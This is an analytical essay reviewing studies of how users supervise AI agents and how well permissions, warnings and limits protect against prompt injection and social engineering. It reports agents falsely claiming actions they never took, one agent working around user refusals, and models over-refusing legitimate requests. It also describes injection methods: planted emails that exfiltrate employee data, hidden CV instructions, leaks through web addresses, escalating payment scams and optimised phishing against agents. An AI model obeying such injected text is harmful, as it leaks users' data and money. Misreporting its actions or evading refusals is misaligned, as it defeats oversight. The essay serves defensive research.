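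Li and colleagues also report conflicting group sizes for the three warnings, which complicates the comparison between them. They give 101, 103 and 99 people when describing the design but 183, 60 and 60 in the results, and only the second set fits the published percentages. Random assignment with equal chances would almost never produce such an uneven split. The researchers may have intended it, or they may have filled the groups at different times, in which case the groups could differ in more than their warnings. The advantage of the reminder and the alert over the disclaimer is unlikely to be due to chance, but the alert's smaller advantage over the reminder, 45 against 36 in 180 tasks, could easily be.

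The alert also had an unrealistic advantage. Every task contained an attack, so no participant learned from repeated false alarms to ignore it. Even so, in three quarters of the tasks with the alert, the participant said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. This supports the pessimistic view better than the 8.6 percent figure does, because the alert had prompted these participants to look.

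Li and colleagues found that people who missed the attack often reported increased trust in AI, particularly if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One IT professional who missed an attack said the alert made them feel safer overall. Such users seem to treat a warning as evidence that someone is handling the problem, so a warning may lead them to rely more heavily on an agent that has just acted against them. Without an unwarned group, it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the warnings, because finishing three tasks with a helpful agent might also raise trust.

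Li and colleagues nevertheless recommend interruptions, partly because participants with the alert rated the experience as the most pleasant. But within that group, people who missed the attack despite the alert gave a higher average rating (4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed it (3.96).

### Whether experts do worse

Li and colleagues claim that technical professionals are worse at noticing attacks than other people, which they call the expert's paradox. They suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output but trust the process behind it. Professionals did score lower with all three warnings. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and group sizes.

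| Warning | Technical professionals noticed | Other participants noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 14 of 207 tasks (6.8%) | 33 of 342 tasks (9.6%) |
| Reminder | 16 of 87 tasks (18.4%) | 20 of 93 tasks (21.5%) |
| Alert | 14 of 63 tasks (22.2%) | 31 of 117 tasks (26.5%) |

These gaps are too small to support the claim. If expertise made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the first row about one time in four. The three rows combined give 12.3 percent for professionals and 15.2 percent for the others, a gap that chance would produce about one time in five. Both calculations treat every task as independent, although each person did three, so the evidence is even weaker than these figures imply.

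The most striking comparison comes from the task with the harmful package, where none of the professionals noticed anything, but 8.1 percent of the other participants did. Those figures fit 0 of 22 people and 3 of 37, so the paradox in this task depends on three people. If those three had been distributed at random among the 59 participants, all of them would have fallen outside the professional group about a quarter of the time.

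It is also doubtful that the study compared experts with laypeople. The professionals appear to be the 119 participants with technical jobs, and most of the tasks, such as booking travel or writing cover letters, had nothing to do with their expertise. For the coding tasks, which did, the researchers recruited people with relevant backgrounds, so many of the "general users" in those tasks could probably program.

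A result about education is statistically stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6 percent of attacks, compared with 10.7 percent for everyone else, and a gap this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. The result is worth following up, but an advanced degree, which could be in any subject, is a poor measure of expertise in the task.

An experiment with programmers suggests instead that expertise helps. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports on 36 people who each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made an error that caused the automatic tests to fail in two, and made a silent error that the tests did not catch in two. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors. Self-described beginners fixed 16.7 percent, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced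 programmers 57.1 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, repairing code takes more skill than noticing that something is odd, and no attacker had tried to disguise the errors. Still, this modest result in favour of expertise is a better guide than a paradox that rests on a handful of people.

### Why people miss attacks

Li and colleagues identify six thinking errors from participants' comments. In task-focused tunnelling, users concentrate so hard on the task that they don't take in warnings. In partial verification, they check the first few results and trust the rest. Utility override means accepting known risks because the agent is so useful, and transparency preference means reading a warning as a sign that the system is trustworthy. Algorithmic adherence is the assumption that an agent that performs well must also be safe. Vigilance degradation means gradually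 becoming less careful after good experiences.

The researchers believe that these errors build on each other. People check a useful agent less, trust it more as it continues to succeed, and eventually defer to it entirely. This is plausible and fits what psychologists have found with other kinds of automation. But the evidence is a selection of quotations from people who used three different agents for a few minutes each, and such an escalation would take weeks to observe.

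Dissanayake and colleagues recorded what each participant did, so they could trace where checking failed. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent error, participants made some check beyond the required tests. In 23 tasks these checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In 35, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the error, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

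In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this. A participant had to think of testing a charge together with an equal refund, which should total zero. People who missed an error seldom suspected it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they failed to fix one. So most of these participants did check, but they checked the wrong things and felt reassured, which is harder to fix with a reminder than not checking at all.

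Li and colleagues also conclude that people who notice attacks tend to have a "security mindset" of healthy scepticism, but their evidence is inconsistent. In one table, participants who noticed an attack had started out with less trust in AI than those who did not, 3.68 against 3.96 out of 5. In another, participants with high and low initial trust noticed attacks at almost the same rate, 8.3 and 8.2 percent. The second table cannot cover the whole experiment, because participants noticed 14.1 percent of attacks overall, and it appears to leave out the two stronger warnings. Sceptical people may make better use of warnings, or the first result may be due to chance. Its p-value, the usual measure of how easily chance could produce such a gap, is also reported inconsistently, as 0.021 in the text and 0.007 in the table.

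Other differences are much larger but harder to interpret. People who had little trust in the agent's output noticed 23.2 percent of attacks, compared with 7.0 percent for the rest. However, participants rated their trust after finishing the task, in the same questionnaire that asked whether they had seen anything odd, so spotting something like an invented citation may have caused their low trust. The same objection applies to the finding that people who said they had relied on their own judgement noticed 19.6 percent of attacks, compared with about 11 percent for everyone else.

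The evidence for previous bad experience with AI is stronger. It was associated with more noticing in both tables, and participants reported it before they encountered any of the attacks.

### Whether practice would help

If bad experiences teach people to be careful, it makes sense to provide some safely. Li and colleagues propose using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", in which users face simulated attacks and learn from their mistakes. Their main evidence is that over 90 percent of the people who noticed an attack with the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future. But these people needed the training least, and they were reporting only an intention. Before the same study, three quarters of participants had said they often check AI output, and most then missed every attack.

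Companies have tried something similar with phishing for years, by sending employees fake phishing emails and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks. Early laboratory studies found that this worked. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, then tested it on more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. They randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of training or to none, and sent ten simulated campaigns over eight months. Training reduced the failure rate by only 2 percent. The wording of the email mattered far more. Some lures fooled 1 or 2 percent of recipients, and others fooled more than 30 percent.

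Part of the reason was that few people studied the lesson. Only those who clicked on a lure saw any training, and over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click on a later lure, although people who finish such lessons may be more careful to begin with. A simulator that everyone has to complete would reach more people and might get more of them to study the lesson, but gains from security training fade. Earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review found that improvements in knowledge disappeared within one to five months.

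Feedback seemed to help the programmers. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 27.8 percent in the first round to 51.4 percent in the second. Participants chose better tests and understood the results better, though they checked no more often than before. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks.

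The effect of a single visible failure was much shorter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If larger studies confirm it, a user who trains on a simulator and then works for months with an agent that is rarely attacked will have lost most of her extra care by the time an attack occurs.

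## The view that users adjust their reliance to risk and experience

The participants in HAT-Lab had used their agents for a few minutes, and the researchers had decided what the agents could open. People who work with an agent every day set its access themselves and have months to learn what it does well. A more hopeful view is that they use this freedom sensibly, checking closely when a mistake would be serious and barely at all when it would be minor. On this view, as they gain experience with an agent, they stop approving each step and instead watch it work, interrupting when something looks wrong.

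On this view, users can adjust their reliance to risk without recognising when an agent has been manipulated. A user who doesn't give her agent access to her bank account won't lose money from that account when the agent obeys a stranger, even if she doesn't notice. Users skip most checks, but this is a weak objection because many checks aren't worth the effort. The view depends on users reserving their attention and firmest limits for the places where an attacker could do the most damage.

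### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission prompts, then surveyed 115 more to see how common the interviewees' habits were. Only the 107 respondents who had noticed an agent asking for permission received the questions about permissions.

Most of these people say they vary their scrutiny with the risk. They look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6 percent) and at unexpected requests (63.6 percent). They are less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task (67.3 percent) and more likely to grant one when the agent works in an isolated environment (82.2 percent). One interviewee, whose agent had asked to delete the computer's C drive, now asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers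 to delete it by hand.

Many also set limits that apply to every task: 61.7 percent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9 percent would never let it into their email or other personal information, and 56.1 percent would never let it act as the computer's administrator. The rule about email would have prevented the theft of the tax documents, because the user would never have connected her mailbox. A programmer can easily keep that rule, since an agent can write code without reading anyone's mail, but someone who wants help with her inbox would have to give up that help.

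In the same survey, however, only 47.7 percent of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third (33.6 percent) said they have become less careful over time. In answer to another question, 70.1 percent said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least 22 percent of respondents claimed close attention but did not say they read the requests carefully.

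Deadlines also affect reliance. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of the code the agent produced. That may be reasonable if the code is unimportant, but a deadline doesn't indicate how much damage an attack would do.

Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, LinkedIn and online forums, and they acknowledge that people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to take part. They also think respondents understate how careless they have become. The survey is good evidence that practitioners know which requests deserve care, but weaker evidence that they give that care at the end of a long day.

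### From approving to watching

Usage records avoid the problem of self-report. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 percent. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise. A new user who approves each step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent work and steps in when it goes wrong.

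This is the best behavioural evidence for the hopeful view, and it is consistent with a survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 69.2 percent of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop their agents. But there are other possible explanations. As Anthropic points out, new users start with approval prompts because that is the default, so some of the shift may come from people learning that they can change the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

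The two ends of the curve probably also represent different people. The data cover only users who joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so a user had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750. These heavy users may have been more willing to give the agent freedom from the beginning.

The size of the rise in interventions is open to interpretation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The intervention rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still didn't intervene in about 91 percent of turns.

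Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell instead, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Sensible users would intervene less as a model improves. But if a rise in interruptions counts as active monitoring and a fall counts as earned trust, then no change in their number could be evidence against the view that users adjust their reliance to risk and experience, so the number gives that view little support.

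Another result from the same study is harder to reconcile with that view. Anthropic also studied agents that other companies have built on its models, using Claude to judge whether a person was involved in each action. A person was involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 percent on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. By contrast, several practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they review complex work more carefully. Complexity is not the same as risk, and approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Still, people were least involved in the tasks that were hardest to supervise, and those are not necessarily the tasks where supervision matters least.

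### What an interruption can show

An interruption shows that the user was watching and saw something she didn't want. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, describes a user who asked for a change to a README file. The agent began running installation commands instead, and the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. If an injection had caused those commands, the user would presumably have stopped the attack without knowing there was one.

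Most interruptions have ordinary causes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32 percent, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Suspected tampering is not among the listed reasons, although these cover only 68 percent of cases. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reasons from a survey of 203 developers. Of these, 65 percent said they interrupt when an agent misunderstands the task, and 34 percent when it is about to run a risky command.

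Users rarely interrupt because of attacks, but this doesn't show that they miss attacks. Attacks are so uncommon that they would account for a tiny share of interruptions even if users stopped every one. Calculating a catch rate requires the number of sessions that contained a successful injection and the number of those that the user stopped in time. Anthropic's study doesn't provide either number.

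The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which gives users little time to intervene. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people watch a screen for that long. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each prompt from someone new to a task sets off about five actions, compared with twelve for an expert. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differ in the same way, new users interrupt about once in 100 actions and experienced users about once in 133. This comparison is rough because expertise in a task is not the same as experience with the agent. But an attacker may need only one action, so the rate per action matters, and by that measure experienced users interrupt slightly less.

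Users can also watch an agent without being able to judge or steer it. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports interviews with 12 people who had used coding agents for more than a year and finds a gap between observing an agent and controlling it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 coding sessions in which developers actively managed their agents but also relied on them for some of the work of understanding and validating the code. A user who relies on the agent to tell her whether its work is sound has little independent basis for interrupting it.

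### Approvals, plans and settings

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, which makes them look much less discriminating than this view suggests. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic put the figure at 93 percent and blamed approval fatigue. An interviewee of Salerno and colleagues said that an agent is supposed to save time, and it doesn't if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

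Yet the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting work. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that users scrutinise plans but click through permission prompts.

That is part of the explanation, but a plan also gives the user more to reject than a permission prompt does. A user can dislike a plan's approach for many reasons unrelated to safety, and rejecting it early takes little effort and can save an hour of wasted work. A permission prompt often concerns a small step in an approach the user has already accepted. Anthropic estimates that in a typical session people make about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Users thus focus on the decisions they have opinions about. That is a sensible way to get good work out of an agent, but an attacker could exploit it with an injection that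 adds one harmful command and leaves the plan unchanged.

Many users have also set Claude Code to ask for permission less often. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of people who actively use Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands without asking. That share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

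A standing rule can help users spend their attention well. If an agent runs the same harmless test forty times a day, a user who permanently approves that test can read the remaining prompts more carefully. But many users' rules are much broader than that. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users allow any shell command and another 43 percent have rules for interpreters, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python". Python can delete files, read passwords and send data over the internet, so the second kind of rule permits nearly everything the first does. If all these percentages refer to the same group of users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

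Some of them surely understood this and accepted the risk, for example because the agent ran on a machine with nothing valuable on it. Others probably just wanted to stop having to approve their own scripts and didn't realise how much else they had allowed. Only the first group adjusted its reliance to the risk, and we can't tell the two groups apart from the settings data.

### Why a high approval rate does not prove inattention

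Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, by default, Claude Code asks for approval of every file write and shell command. Nearly all of these are ordinary steps in work the user requested, and Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8 percent irreversible.

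Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful action. A user who judged every prompt correctly would approve 99.9 percent of them. Real users approve 97 percent, so they refuse about 30 in 1,000, when safety alone requires refusing only one. The approval rate is the same whether those 30 refusals include the harmful action or all concern commands that the user found clumsy.

The average can also hide large differences between people. If 70 percent of users approved everything without reading it and the other 30 percent refused one request in ten, the overall approval rate would again be 97 percent, which matches neither group's rate.

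A better test is to plant a harmful request and count how many people refuse it. In an experiment Anthropic ran with paid testers, about 17 percent refused a clearly dangerous command early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more prompts. This is much stronger evidence of approval fatigue than the 97 percent figure, because the command was equally dangerous at both points.

Changes over months are harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject) from coding agents. Approvals rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. The number of comments on the code fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. Over roughly the same period, approvals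 of human programmers' pull requests in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards everybody.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than well-founded trust does. They argue that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before. That argument isn't convincing, because someone who has learned that an agent's code is usually sound has good reason to inspect it less. Comments also mostly point out problems, so reviewers would write fewer of them if the code had fewer problems.

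Yu and colleagues' statistical analysis links the rise in approval more to each reviewer's experience than to the date. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that updates to the agents made the code better for everyone. But people may also learn to give agents clearer instructions and more suitable tasks. Yu and colleagues accept that rising approval would be rational if the agents improved, but they had no direct measure of code quality. The rise could therefore mean either that reviewers had learned something or that they had stopped checking the code.

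### How visible errors change trust

If users learn from experience, their trust should fall after an agent fails them. Surveys and experiments suggest that it often does, as long as they find out about the failure. When Ryser and colleagues asked people how hallucinations had affected their trust in language models, 49 percent reported no change, 20 percent a minor loss and 31 percent a significant loss. No change can be a reasonable response from someone who already expected errors.

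Many people check a model's output more when more is at stake. In the same survey, 38 percent said they always verify the output, 51 percent selectively, and 11 percent never. One participant's rule was to check more when an error would have a greater impact, when they were less able to judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when the answer seemed less logical. A careful designer would recommend something similar, although the last criterion helps only when wrong answers seem illogical.

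Some participants said they always verified output but also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically. If a user does this with an agent that summarises her mail, she checks none of its output. Ryser and colleagues also recognise that trust stays misplaced when people fail to notice an error. Some of their participants lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a hallucination.

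*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) examines in more detail how trust falls and recovers. In its experiment, participants saw a series of answers from an AI system, each with a stated level of confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and immediately learned the result. Partway through, some participants saw wrong answers that the system had given with high confidence.

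Five confidently wrong answers cut the average bet by about 1.4 cents. More than 25 questions later, these participants were still betting less, 5.3 cents on average compared with 6.8 cents in a group that had seen no such errors. By then they could again tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the other group, 90 percent of the time against 92, but they were still less willing to act on their judgement and earned less as a result. A single confidently wrong answer had a smaller effect that could easily have been due to chance.

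When the system was confidently wrong only about mathematics or only about trivia, participants lowered their bets on both subjects, but more on the one with the errors. This partly supports the hopeful view, since people did distinguish between the system's strengths and weaknesses. It also suggests that a few conspicuous mistakes can lead people to rely too little on the system for work it does well.

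For manipulable agents, the most important feature of the experiment is that participants always found out immediately whether the system had been right, so they could adjust their bets. The mail user got no such feedback, and most users will go a long time without a failure to learn from. People who learn from experience will therefore adjust their reliance to an agent's ordinary mistakes, which may be a poor guide to how easily an attacker can redirect it. An agent that writes flawless summaries might still obey an instruction that an attacker has put in an email.

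Some visible failures are relevant to security. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the work another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Such an experience gives users reason to doubt that refusing a request will limit what the agent does, whoever is instructing it.

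### Whether users' rules of thumb fit the threat

Since users learn little about manipulation from experience, much depends on whether their general rules happen to protect them. Limits on access protect them best. An agent that has never had the user's passwords can't give them to an attacker, however convincing the attacker's email is. A sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, also limits access, and more than four in five practitioners are more willing to grant a request when the agent runs in one. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but laborious to maintain, and notes that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. A user who lets her sandboxed agent read documentation online can therefore no longer rely on that isolation.

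Caution about destructive actions is less suited to preventing attacks. Salerno and colleagues found that 69.2 percent of the practitioners they surveyed are less likely to grant a request to delete files. This caution is a good defence against overreach, and when it fails, a backup can often undo the damage. But an attacker can steal data without deleting anything, and a backup does not restore the secrecy of a leaked document.

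Checking whether a request fits the task would expose a crude attack, such as one that makes a mail agent search for tax documents. The check fails when the attacker makes the instruction look like part of the task, as with the fake developer guide in HAT-Lab.

The most widely supported rule is to favor read-only access, which 105 of 107 respondents (98.1 percent) were more comfortable granting than other permissions. This makes sense for most purposes, since an agent that can only read cannot overwrite a file or send an email. If the mail user had given her agent read-only access, it could not have forwarded her documents.

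But reading is also how an indirect injection reaches the model. Anthropic says that in auto mode, Claude can read and search files without review because those actions can't change anything. A separate program then scans the results, including files and web pages, for text that appears intended to take control of the agent. A user who approves a read request usually considers only whether the agent may see the file, and has no easy way to assess what instructions the file might contain.

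The reasons for caution that Salerno and colleagues describe follow this pattern. Practitioners worry about which folder a file is in, how sensitive it is and where their data will go, but the reasons don't include who wrote the text. Their caution about reading is meant to keep secrets from the agent, which is worthwhile, but it wouldn't lead them to suspect an injection in a public web page or a stranger's bug report, since neither contains anything secret.

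Read-only access may also let an agent leak data. In Radware's attack on ChatGPT, the agent leaked data by opening a web address, which a user would probably think of as reading. If her agent can open both private files and any web address, it can send her files to a stranger without write permission.

Permission prompts make it hard to see the risk of combining actions because they present one action at a time. Suppose an agent asks to read a customer's message, then to open a folder of contracts, then to look something up on a website. Each request is routine for answering a customer. Allowing all three in the same session is dangerous because the message can contain an instruction to take secrets from the folder and send them out in the web address the agent visits. To guard against this, a user would have to decide before the session which of the three actions the agent could do without.

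## The view that an agent should be trusted like an employee who can be deceived

Employers routinely limit the harm a deceived employee can do. A shop can't predict which customer will lie to its staff, so it decides in advance how much an employee may refund and which records the employee may open. In March 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers treat agents the same way. Users can also set limits on an agent in advance, and doing so doesn't require them to recognise attacks, which most people do badly, or to learn from failures they never see. How well this works for them depends on how closely an agent resembles an employee.

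### Limiting what a deceived worker can do

According to OpenAI, early prompt injections were often blunt commands, for example in an edited Wikipedia article, and models with no training against them tended to follow them. As models improved, attackers began using techniques from social engineering, the practice of deceiving people into giving access, information or money.

OpenAI gives the example of an attack email that outside researchers reported to it in 2025. The email looks like a colleague's note about a restructuring and lists tasks such as finalising job descriptions, checking a budget, and finding an employee's name and address in the inbox. It then claims that the reader's assistant has full authorization to process employee profiles and tells the assistant to submit the details to a "compliance validation system" at a public address. In testing, the attack worked 50 percent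 of the time. The user's request helped the attacker because it told ChatGPT to check every source in the day's email that might have information about her new employee process.

Many developers put a filter in front of the agent to sort malicious text from ordinary text. OpenAI says these filters usually miss emails like this one, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. It therefore looks at how companies protect human staff. A customer service worker can issue refunds and gift cards, and some customers will falsely claim that a refund never arrived, or make threats to get one. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some of these customers to succeed anyway, so its software caps refunds and flags suspected phishing.

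OpenAI combines this with an older method from software security. To do harm, an attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning an action that is dangerous in the wrong context. Reading a stranger's email is a source, and sending data to a third party is a sink. ChatGPT guards that sink with a mechanism called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when the agent is about to pass a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the step and tells the agent to find another way. The check covers web addresses that the agent opens, the route used in Radware's attack.

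Safe Url's main strength is that it doesn't have to recognise the lie that persuaded the agent. It can't help when the harm stays inside the conversation, as when a summary includes a false instruction to change a supplier's payment details. When it asks for confirmation, the outcome again depends on the user's attention, although she sees exactly what information would be sent.

### What this means for a user

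OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human in the same position would be subject to, and users can ask the same question. Suppose the mail user hired a temporary assistant to go through her inbox, knowing that strangers could write to him all day and that he would believe some of them. She would keep her tax folder locked. She might let him draft replies for her to send, or let him write only to people she already corresponds with. She would take these precautions even if he seemed very bright, because she would assume that somebody would eventually fool him.

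Financial losses are easier to limit than leaks of confidential information. With a refund cap of $50, one successful lie costs at most $50. The harm from a leaked document can't be capped this way, so the user has to limit which files the agent can open or who can receive them.

A spending cap also has to cover the total spent. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could make payments and open password managers against simulated fraudsters. One recurring tactic was to start with a small request, such as a ¥50 registration fee, and work up to ¥3,000 or more. The agents judged each request separately and didn't notice the risk building up. A weekly limit would stop a patient attacker who could get past a limit on each payment. In one group of tasks, the agent also had its own daily allowance of $100,000, and 69.4 percent of the losses in that group came out of it. Giving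 an agent its own budget protects a user only if she can afford to lose all of it.

David C recommends a stricter rule, which he credits to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person would have. A customer service worker can still give refunds while talking to a customer, but an agent under this rule could not. Since anyone can send the mail user an email, an agent reading her inbox could neither open her private files nor send anything. That would have protected the tax documents completely, but it would also prevent useful work, such as answering a customer from the company's own records. A sensible user might accept some losses where they can be capped, and follow the stricter rule for anything she could not bear to lose.

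### Objections to the comparison

In December 2025, OpenAI had already compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering on the web, which nobody has fully solved either. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, and people can learn to resist them. Prompt injection works because language models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's, and only the developer can fix that. The Decoder argues that OpenAI's comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least implies that it's acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

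This objection fits what OpenAI said in December better than what it said in March. In December, its stated goal was for users to trust the agent like a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", and a user who did so would be less careful. In March, it compared the agent to a customer service worker whom outsiders will sometimes deceive, where the employer's systems contain the damage rather than the customer's vigilance.

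The claim that people can learn to resist scams is also weaker than it sounds. Ho and colleagues found that phishing training barely helped staff at UC San Diego Health. Models have improved much faster at resisting attacks, which succeeded less often against Claude Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5.

David C objects to a different comparison, with SQL injection, and prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. He doubts that programmers can fix this flaw in a language model as they can in an ordinary program. His remedy, fixed rules outside the model, is nonetheless close to OpenAI's. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

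So people who disagree about why agents can be manipulated largely agree about today's limits. The cause matters more for how long the limits should last. OpenAI expects that a "maximally intelligent" model could resist social engineering better than a person, although it won't be practical for every application. If agents fail because they are gullible, users could gradually give them more freedom as they become more capable, as employers do with experienced staff, but greater capability might not be enough if agents fail because instructions and data arrive in one stream of text.

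He and colleagues provide some evidence on this. In their tests, a fraudster played by GPT-5.4 could only send messages while posing as a relative, colleague or official. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised payment or leaked sensitive information. They then repeated the tasks with commands added to the fraudster's messages, such as an order to ignore safety rules and transfer the money immediately. The table shows attack success rates for five of the 11 models on the Chinese-language tasks.

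| Model | Persuasion alone | Persuasion plus injected commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% |

Adding an injected command made GPT-5.4 far easier to deceive but made Opus 4.6 harder to deceive, apparently because the blunt command made Opus more cautious. This suggests that injection isn't just another persuasive trick, which should have made every model somewhat easier to deceive. He and colleagues go too far, however, in concluding that resistance to persuasion and resistance to injection are independent. The two rates have a correlation of about 0.65 across all 11 models, and both partly measure persuasion because no condition tested injection alone. The results do support The Decoder on one point, which is that users can't assume an agent that resists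 a con artist will also ignore an injected command.

Instructions to be careful also don't work on an agent as they would on an employee. Adding safety instructions to GPT-5.4 cut the success rate of persuasion alone from 18.1 to 0.6 percent, but attacks with injected commands still succeeded 45.0 percent of the time. The model also wrongly refused legitimate requests from real contacts more often than most employers would tolerate, 45 percent of the time without the safety instructions and 55 percent with them.

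### Where agents differ from employees

Employees make mistakes at different times. Of the 19,789 people in Ho and colleagues' trial, 9.7 percent clicked on a phishing link in the first month, and 56 percent had clicked on at least one after eight months. Only 3.5 percent clicked on four or more. If every employee had been equally likely to click on any given email, about 65 percent would have clicked at least once. The actual figure is close to that, so the clicks were spread fairly evenly across employees. An email that fools one person won't fool most of her colleagues, and one of them may report it.

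Agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses. If an email fools one user's agent half the time, it should fool other users' agents about half the time too, provided they have similar settings and receive similar requests. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Bots Take the Bait* that one deceptive web page could cause thousands of identical unsafe actions. They tested five web agent frameworks, all running on GPT-4o, with pages that used persuasion but no injected commands. The attacks succeeded 67.5 percent of the time on average. Copies of an agent don't always fail together, because a model's output varies from run to run. But a colleague's year of using the same agent without trouble gives a user little more reason to believe it would withstand a new attack.

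An attacker can also rehearse on their own copy of an agent without alerting anyone, which a con artist can't do with a company's staff. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested the effect of such practice on six agents that were handling an inbox. At first, all six caught every phishing email taken from public collections and complied with none of them. A program then revised a set of instructions for writing phishing emails, tried the resulting emails on each agent, and kept only the changes that made the agent do worse. The emails could use persuasion but not injected commands or fake system messages. Four of the agents became much easier to fool, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed little, a difference that the test with public emails hadn't revealed.

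Developers can also rehearse attacks. OpenAI's automated attacker tries an injection in a simulator, receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack. OpenAI then trains its agents against the attacks that worked. An outside attacker would normally see much less of the agent's reasoning, but needs only one attack that the developer missed.

Hidden text has no good parallel among employees. David C describes a job applicant whose CV contains invisible instructions for the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. A human recruiter would see a normal CV, and one who discovered the hidden words would reject the applicant for cheating. When a letter fools an employee, a manager can often see how by reading it, but a user who reads the CV that fooled her agent may find nothing in it that would have fooled anyone. Even in OpenAI's example, where the email resembled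 office correspondence, a human assistant would probably have found it odd that the sender announced what the assistant was authorised to do.

Employers also depend on what staff tell them, and agents' reports can be unreliable in ways that few employees' are. In He and colleagues' tests, agents sometimes claimed to have called the police without using any tool to do so. The researchers counted 54 false claims of this general kind from GPT-6 and 195 from Opus 4.6 across 160 Chinese tasks. On average, the models checked only 14.5 percent of the claims they could have checked, and no model checked more than 31.6 percent. If an agent tells a user that it has confirmed a payment request with her brother, she should look for a record of the call.

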